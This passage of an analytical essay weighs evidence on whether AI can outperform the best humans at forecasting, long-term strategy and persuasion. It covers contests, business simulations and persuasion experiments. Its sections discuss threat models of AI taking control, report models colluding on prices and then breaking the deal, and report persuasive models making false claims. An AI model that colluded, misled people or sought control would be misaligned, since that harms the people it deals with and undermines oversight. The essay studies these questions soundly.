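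By that measure, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035). The gap between the two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus still takes the results for Cassi and the superforecasters seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

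Changes in the published scores can also mislead. The institute now reports a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between. Dominus explains that their index fell because the pool of questions had become harder, which moved the scale for everyone. The AI score rose anyway, so the real improvement was larger than the change in published scores.

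In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better than individuals. This strong objection bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams. The company also argues that AI systems may be copying the market prices in their instructions, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. But the superforecasters saw market prices too, as Dominus points out, and some used them in their reasoning. A system that only copied the price would also have scored well below Cassi's.

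### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a better comparison in some respects, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, competes against the ten AI systems, or bots, that do best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

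In the spring 2026 contest, the teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects from elections to petrol prices, all resolved within a few months. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said.

On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. A score of zero is a tie. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 49%, the bots would score about −20.

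| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6 to 6 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. The approximate summer interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The summer score is very close to zero, but the interval is wide enough to allow a modest lead for either side.

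Individual Pros keep more of a lead over the bots than their team does. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer only four did, although Pros still took six of the top ten places. Simply adding bots to a team doesn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the best ten.

AI systems have had more striking success in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. But first place among hundreds depends partly on luck. Preseen, a company whose system came third in the spring cup, finished outside the top five in the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a newsletter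 article by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI is as good as the best human forecasters.

So far these results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The Metaculus team contest comes closest to what they described because it uses trained people who can learn from one another, although many of its questions have nothing to do with geopolitics. The bots in that contest have matched the people but not beaten them.

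The rival forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* is harder to judge. It would count as correct if AI had a lower Brier score than well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions. Cassi's lead over market prices comes close to meeting that standard, but its data end in August, and the lead is clear only if one accepts the reason for not correcting for multiple tests.

### What the AI systems do better

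An AI system could match or beat people at forecasting because it reads more, because its probabilities are better calibrated, or because it judges the same evidence better. Reading more raises the ceiling on accuracy by adding information that reduces otherwise irreducible error, whereas better judgement would show that people were misusing information they already had.

The evidence is strongest for speed and coverage. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, for reasons that included the number of different cold viruses and the cost of cleaning indoor air. Telling the Future estimates that a language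 model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. To answer two Metaculus questions, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

AI systems also caught up first on dataset questions, where looking up long records of past values helps most. But market questions don't test judgement alone. Good Judgment notes that these questions have included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

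Trading profits are further, but weak, evidence that AI systems can find errors in market prices. According to the Hindustan Times article, FutureSearch made 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and choosing the most successful traders afterwards selects for luck as well as skill. A trader can also profit by reacting to news before others do, without understanding it any better.

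Calibration probably explains part of the improvement too. Metaculus applied a simple correction formula to all its bots' probabilities, which improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, about as much as language models were gaining on ForecastBench in a year. The formula adds no knowledge of the world, and an organiser could apply one to people's forecasts as well. If AI takes a clear lead, it would be worth recalibrating both sides' forecasts before comparing them, which would also address Narayanan and Kapoor's caveat.

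A good forecaster needs to be well calibrated and also able to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A person who gave a 70% chance to every event in a group where 70% happened would be perfectly calibrated but unable to make that distinction. Superforecasters are unusually good at it. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could do this 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters in that study were therefore performing well below the limit of human ability.

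There is less evidence that AI has better judgement than the best people, and some evidence that it has worse. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, describes a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations referred heavily to market prices, which suggests that it depended on other people's judgement. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut while the market put the chance in the low 90s. That one forecast shows little, since the market's was nearly as good, and the company is describing its own record.

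AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such questions about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional questions depend more on understanding cause and effect, and they are closer to what someone choosing a policy needs to know.

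If AI caught up mainly because it covers more information, Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that trained people make good use of the information they have. But their limit would then apply to what a human team can read in a few days. A system that can read every local newspaper and government record has a lower irreducible error, even if the world is no less random.

### How to recognise a ceiling

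Two forecasters can have the same score without either being near the ceiling. If AI is improving quickly, its score must pass the human score at some point, and a contest held then will end in a draw. The Metaculus results fit this explanation, since the bots gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They also fit a ceiling close to the human level, since the bots gained only about one point the following season, but that change was too small and uncertain (p = 0.784) to show whether progress had slowed.

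Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues that forecasting is already close to its limit. The study found that markets reduced the typical error of simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues. If thousands of traders with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, most of the remaining error may be irreducible. Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, sets out Reeves's argument and replies to it.

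Alexander replies that the scale makes large improvements look small. In the football data, a model that used each team's record was only 0.8 percentage points better than one that used only which team was at home. The market's further gain was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were. Sports leagues also use salary caps and similar rules to keep matches close, because few people would watch a predictable sport. Football markets beat a forecast of 50% on every game by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus Pros beat the same forecast by 0.13 on their questions, which are mostly about world events.

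The reply shows that the football limit can't be applied directly to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much better than the Pros a forecaster could do. Some of the Pros' larger advantage comes from easy questions that everyone can get right, such as whether one peaceful neighbour will bomb another next month.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. He estimates that AI would score 56 if it improved on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 65 if it improved by as much as the best human team has improved on ordinary superforecasters. A gain like that of chess programs over grandmasters would bring it to 85.

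These scores correspond to modest changes in probability. Suppose a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. An AI system with a score of 56 would give it 54% on average, one with 65 would give it 56%, and one with 85 would give it 62%. Alexander calls these conversions rough. More importantly, each estimate assumes that AI will make a gain similar to some past one, so the estimates can't show whether people already forecast as well as possible. But they show that AI could be far ahead of people by the standards of forecasting contests and still be uncertain about most things.

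A better test would be to average the forecasts of people and AI. If one forecast is 60% and the other 80%, the Brier score of their average, 70%, is better than the mean of their two scores by exactly 0.01, whether or not the event happens. In general the gain is (a − b)²/4, where a and b are the two forecasts. If people and AI have equal scores overall but often disagree, the average must beat both, so neither can have been at the ceiling for the information they had between them. Metaculus could run this test on forecasts it already has. A very small gain would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that both are close to the ceiling or that they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are quite possible, since language models learn from human writing and both can see the same market prices.

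The best evidence that people are near the ceiling would be if AI models stayed level with teams of trained forecasters for several years while becoming much better at other work and gaining access to more information. Developers could still have failed to train AI well for forecasting, so the evidence would be more convincing if systems built in very different ways all stopped at about the same score. The evidence against would be an AI lead over such teams that kept growing on new questions, after both sides' forecasts were recalibrated. If the lead remained when both sides had the same documents and plenty of time, it would also show that AI had better judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment wants a contest in which people can work together and update their forecasts as events unfold,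 which would be a fairer test of the prediction about teams.

If AI takes a clear lead, Narayanan and Kapoor could make two replies based on their published arguments. One is that the lead comes from calibration, which an organiser can check. The other is that people with AI help forecast just as well as AI alone, which is the comparison they prefer. The second reply would abandon much of their original prediction, which was about people with "simple automated tools", because a system that reads thousands of documents and writes its own forecast is not a simple tool.

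## What an advantage in judgement is worth in strategy and persuasion

An AI system that judged situations slightly better than people could gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many decisions it made, how soon it learned the results, and how its rivals responded. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that the gain would be small in long-term strategy. They accept that AI may one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields, but doubt that this would allow it to take control of the world from people.

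Their argument starts by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. Work towards a short-term goal produces something others can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design that engineers can test for stability before construction. Long-term goals require a strategy, for a company or a country, that nobody can assess with confidence until they see its results.

Extra skill at processing information is worth less the further ahead one has to predict. Beyond a certain point, even the best weather model does no better than long-run averages. Barak and Edelman expect planning to work the same way, because companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict. If they are right, an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

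Barak and Edelman argue that people will have AI too, so a system with long-term goals of its own would have to beat people who use AI with short-term goals for programming, analysis and defence against hacking. They imagine a contest between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive could check whether market share rose. The AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after calculating thousands of possible continuations. Such plans work in chess, where the rules allow no surprises, but Barak and Edelman see little evidence that they would work elsewhere.

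A takeover would therefore require AI with long-term goals to be far more powerful, in several important fields, than any AI without such goals. They give two further reasons to doubt that it would have such a lead. Engineers may be able to extract the useful short-term parts of a long-term system, and it is hard to train AI by trial and error on tasks whose results come late. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps but only 0.7% survive 500, which leaves the system with few successes to learn from.

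In a struggle for control, an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, but the advantage of such teams over AI alone may not last. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone at chess in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of that type seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human player had nothing left to add.

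Some readers of the essay also objected that an AI system needs to greatly outperform people at only one kind of long-term planning, so the argument has to rule out such an advantage in every kind. Another objection was that scientists and engineers need long-term plans as well. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. If that is typical of good research, an AI system that could replace scientists would already be able to plan far ahead.

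### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their claim about horizons with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. On a scale where the average man scores about 5, doctors average 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. The chief executives are only 0.85 standard deviations above the average. They also earn three times as much as doctors, so it seems unlikely that firms are failing to hire cleverer people.

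This test is too strict. Doctors are only 1.2 standard deviations above average, so the test would also show that medicine doesn't depend on processing information, though Barak and Edelman believe it does. Scores within a single occupation also count against the essay's argument. Chief executives average 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 in firms with 25 to 249, and 6.7 in larger ones. By the essay's definition, decisions that involve more people have longer horizons, so the executives who make longer-horizon decisions score higher.

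AI Impacts suggests that the gap between doctors and executives may also arise because intelligence trades off against other qualities an executive needs, such as charisma. The gap could arise even without a trade-off. Suppose success as an executive depends equally on nine unrelated qualities, including intelligence. Someone three standard deviations above average overall would typically be only one standard deviation above average in each. The Swedish scores fit this account about as well as they fit the original one, and if it is right, a system that was extremely good at all nine would far outperform any human executive.

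AI Impacts also corrects the claim about horizons. Chaos reduces the benefit of each additional unit of intelligence, but it doesn't reduce the skill needed to perform as well as possible, because it is hard to find good rules of thumb and to know when to use them. The gap between AI and people in long-term strategy may therefore be smaller than one might expect, but the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero. People also do many things badly that are not inherently unpredictable.

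### How a small edge compounds

A small advantage can still become a large one if its owner can use it repeatedly. Suppose someone makes a series of even-odds bets, in which they either lose their stake or win the same amount, and wins each bet with probability p. Their capital grows fastest in the long run if they stake a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time. The average growth rate per bet is then

g = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

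and their capital typically doubles every (ln 2)/g bets. Someone who wins 55% of the time should stake 10% of their capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.0050 and a doubling about every 138 bets. Someone who wins 60% of the time should stake 20%, and doubles their capital about every 34 bets. Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so a bettor with twice the edge grows about four times as fast.

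The time this takes depends on how often there is a chance to bet. A trader who wins 55% of the time and bets once every working day doubles their capital in a little over six months. A company that makes one comparable decision a year needs 138 years. This partly supports Barak and Edelman, because a small edge is worth most where decisions are frequent and results arrive quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the bets are independent and cost nothing to make, that the bettor can stake any fraction of their capital, and that they know their true chance of winning. The last assumption matters a great deal. Someone who wins 55% of the time but believes the figure is 60% will stake 20% of their capital, and will slowly lose money despite being right more often than wrong. Even a bettor who stakes the correct amount has about a 28% chance of being behind after 138 bets. Many strategic decisions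 don't allow small stakes, such as whether to fight a war that puts a country's independence at risk.

Rivals can remove the edge altogether. People who keep losing to the same bettor may stop betting, copy the bettor's method or demand better odds. Suppose a bet that pays £1 and has a 55% chance of winning used to cost 50 pence, and competition raises the price to 52.5 pence. That halves the edge, and capital now doubles every 552 bets instead of every 138. At 55 pence, capital doesn't grow at all. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive" because people look for patterns in prices and their trades then erase them.

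An AI system would therefore keep an edge for longer if its rivals couldn't see where the edge came from, couldn't buy a similar system, or couldn't refuse to compete. For example, a country can't leave a war that another country has started in the way that a trader can leave a market. If both sides have equally good short-term AI, only the difference in how well they use it can compound.

### Longer tasks

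METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and related work, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In METR's January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

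METR considers any of these values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound, and we can't tell from it whether progress has sped up or slowed down. In March 2026, METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

A 50% success rate is also much too low for most work. If a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours failed at a constant rate, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. Agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is probably too pessimistic for work that provides regular feedback.

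METR's horizon is also a different measure from the one in Barak and Edelman's argument. A programming task may take 16 hours, but a program can check the result as soon as it is finished. By their definition that is a short-term task, the kind they expected AI to become very good at. METR's results do count against Barak and Edelman's doubts about training. Models have learned to carry out tasks with many more steps than they could in 2022, so delayed results have been a less serious obstacle than the simple calculation suggests.

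### AI systems that run businesses

Experiments in which an AI system runs a small business come closer to testing strategy, because the system's earlier decisions affect the business for months. Andon Labs has run many of them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the company's first simulation, in which a language model ran one vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers by email. Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced by email that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, it emailed again to complain about "unauthorized fees".

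Andon Labs later released a second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any model had earned, though no person has actually done so. The website IntuitionLabs reports that the human baseline in the original simulation was only $844, and that the best models earned several times as much. Whether AI beats people at this task therefore depends heavily on which person it is compared with.

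In another Andon Labs simulation, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran rival vending machines on a busy street in San Francisco for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The simulation shows how rivals' reactions can take away the profit from good decisions, though its results aren't comparable with the $63,000 estimate because the models had to share their customers.

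AI has also run real shops. In mid-2025, in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first because of ill-judged discounts and other errors. Futurism describes a similar trial at a newspaper's office, in which one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within a year Project Vend had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. This shows that Andon Labs was willing to give AI larger businesses to run, but a record of profits would be stronger evidence that AI can run them well.

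The most demanding test so far, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), has an AI agent run a chain of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It bases the simulated customers on sales records from 99 real machines. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to arrive at a shared warehouse, stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent can analyse its sales records and keep a notebook. *AutoVend* tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four ended with less than a program that followed fixed stock-management rules.

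The fixed rules beat the four models in the same uncertain conditions, so the models were below the ceiling. The agents made avoidable mistakes, such as attempting impossible actions, committing to too much stock or the wrong stock, and failing to turn experience into better policies. Barak and Edelman would expect simple rules to win because the future is too uncertain for intelligence to help, but uncertainty doesn't fully explain this result. Sales were hard to predict in detail. When Shi and colleagues tested their customer model on real data it had not seen, its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. But its total was within 0.7%, and the owner of 20 machines can plan around totals. The experiment can't show how far above people the ceiling is, because no human managers took part.

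Running these businesses is also easier than the kind of strategy Barak and Edelman had in mind. A shop manager sees each day what has sold and can adjust the next order, so running a shop for a year is closer to making hundreds of linked short-term decisions than one long-term plan. If AI becomes much better than people at such work, its advantage could compound from one decision to the next even if none of its plans were too elaborate for people to follow.

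### The persuasion prediction

An AI system with a good strategy would often need people to cooperate with it. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with this. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that being more intelligent is of limited use. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on manipulation is fairly low, because chaos in the brain may prevent even a superintelligence from simulating someone to find out which words would work.

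In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to "act against their own self-interest". The self-interest condition is essential to the prediction. They had already dismissed a test in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They also leave open how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

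The AI Futures Project replies, as it does about forecasting, that the best human performance so far need not be the limit. Experiments can now test part of this claim.

### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The conversations shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift ratings by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

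Larger models were more persuasive, but returns diminished. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much added about 3.2. Differences in the later stages of training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts, made the most difference. Models told to give facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. This fits the suspicion that modelling particular people in detail is of little use, although the AI systems had only basic facts about each person and a short explanation of their views.

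The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods were probably a by-product of these methods rather than the reason they worked, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information.

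### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments compared AI systems only with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, and did not know which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics for everyone, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants' views, in points on the 100-point scale, and how much further AI moved them.

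| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards but did not become measurably more persuasive, and AI still led them by 4.1 points. No persuader beat AI by more than chance could explain.

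The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write more slowly and briefly. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it was limited to similar speeds and lengths, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. As in forecasting, AI's advantage seems to come mainly from handling more information, and there is no sign that it chose its words better than the debaters.

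The experiment's design may have caused some of the human disadvantage. Participants couldn't paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team that had prepared hundreds of short passages, with a simple tool to find and send them, might have matched the AI system's output. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about such teams, which nobody has tested. Spoken conversation would also limit how much information AI could deliver.

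Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI system could make up for a small lasting effect by talking to far more people. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a company with enough computers could hold that many at once. But the company would still need people willing to talk, and the participants in this study were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

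### Whether a donation counts

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 people to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI increased the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while the signatures it gained came mainly from people who already agreed. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is better than people at prompting action.

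For one test in their 2026 contest between AI and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on what people gave.

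This result doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition. Before the experiment, they had rejected a £20 donation as evidence, and £1 is a smaller sacrifice. Someone who gives a pound to help children may have done exactly what they wanted. The petition results suggest the same, since AI was best at prompting people to act on views they already held.

The experiments do weaken the reason behind the prediction, which was that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. People are not close to that limit in written arguments about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody is very persuasive when the other person has something to lose, so AI has little room to do better. They may be right, but fraudsters do talk people out of their savings, usually by misleading them about where their interests lie. AI may be well suited to this. Hackenburg and colleagues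 found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

A fair test of the prediction would ask people to make a choice that clearly left them worse off and helped nobody they cared about, such as swapping their bonus for a smaller one. AI systems would compete against trained teams with prepared material. Afterwards, the researchers would tell participants the truth and repay their losses. The stakes would have to be small for ethical reasons, so even a clear win for AI would leave some doubt about whether it could persuade people to do something dangerous.

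## How machines pass the best humans, and what computation forbids

Even an intelligence with all the relevant information would be unable to solve some problems, because no computation can solve them or because the computation would take too long. These limits apply to people as well as to every possible AI system, and they have not stopped programs from playing chess far better than any human or from solving problems that mathematicians wrote to be as hard as possible.

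### What no computer can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claimed to have written one that could. A critic could write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. Computer scientists call problems like this undecidable. The proof rules out a method that always works, but people and programs can still settle many of the cases that come up in practice.

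Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. For many planning and scheduling problems, the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Looking ahead in chess has a similar cost. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, means examining about 35^d positions. A computer with a thousand times more power can therefore look only

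log(1000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9

moves further. Good programs skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, which at best reduces the effective number of options from 35 to its square root, about 6. The same thousandfold increase then adds about four moves. Nobody will ever play perfect chess by examining everything. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷, and a computer that examined a billion a second would need more than 10³⁰ years to get through them.

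The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, show that all methods of learning and search do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, of all the ten-digit sequences of 0s and 1s that begin 0101, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so no way of guessing the next digit beats a coin toss across all of them. The theorems still allow for general intelligence, because languages, physical objects and human behaviour have a great many patterns, while most of those sequences have none. A method that suits the patterns in our world can be better than another at nearly everything people care about, and worse only on problems that nobody meets.

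In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves a related limit on predicting sequences of digits. For any program that predicts the next digit, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong, made by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than the predictor, because it needs only a few extra instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n digits must therefore be at least roughly n digits long itself, so no short program can learn to predict everything, even with unlimited time and data. Legg also shows that, beyond a length of roughly 1,000 digits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor can learn all these sequences, and he expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

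This limit restricts AI less than it might seem to. One simple predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are very slow to generate. If the 100th digit took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to produce it. Few things that people want to predict are this slow to generate. The simple predictor is useless in practice, however, because it tries every short program for an enormous number of steps. A real forecaster runs out of computing power long before Legg's theorem matters. Modern AI systems aren't short programs either, since large language models contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

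All these results apply to human brains too, if a computer could in principle simulate one. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that it could not, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed program could prove. Critics reply that his argument assumes human mathematicians never contradict themselves. In any case, no known person can solve the halting problem or play perfect chess.

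A limit that applies to both people and machines doesn't determine how far apart their abilities are. The computation needed to plan ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a much faster mind might plan only slightly further than we do. Whether this limit matters depends on how much a slightly longer plan helps, and in chess it helps a lot.

### Averaging out human errors

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes do better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the moves, never a board or the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The first two both played at about 1500, well above anyone they had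 learned from, but the third was no better than the best players it had learned from.

The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. A model that makes each move as often as its human examples did will blunder as often as they did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best of its teachers when all of them face the same positions. But a model that always makes the most likely move is in effect taking a vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three players will find it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Most of the gain in the experiment came from a few positions where an individual player might have made a serious mistake.

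Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, which may explain why the third model gained nothing. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like one rated 2000 who does the same. They warn that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

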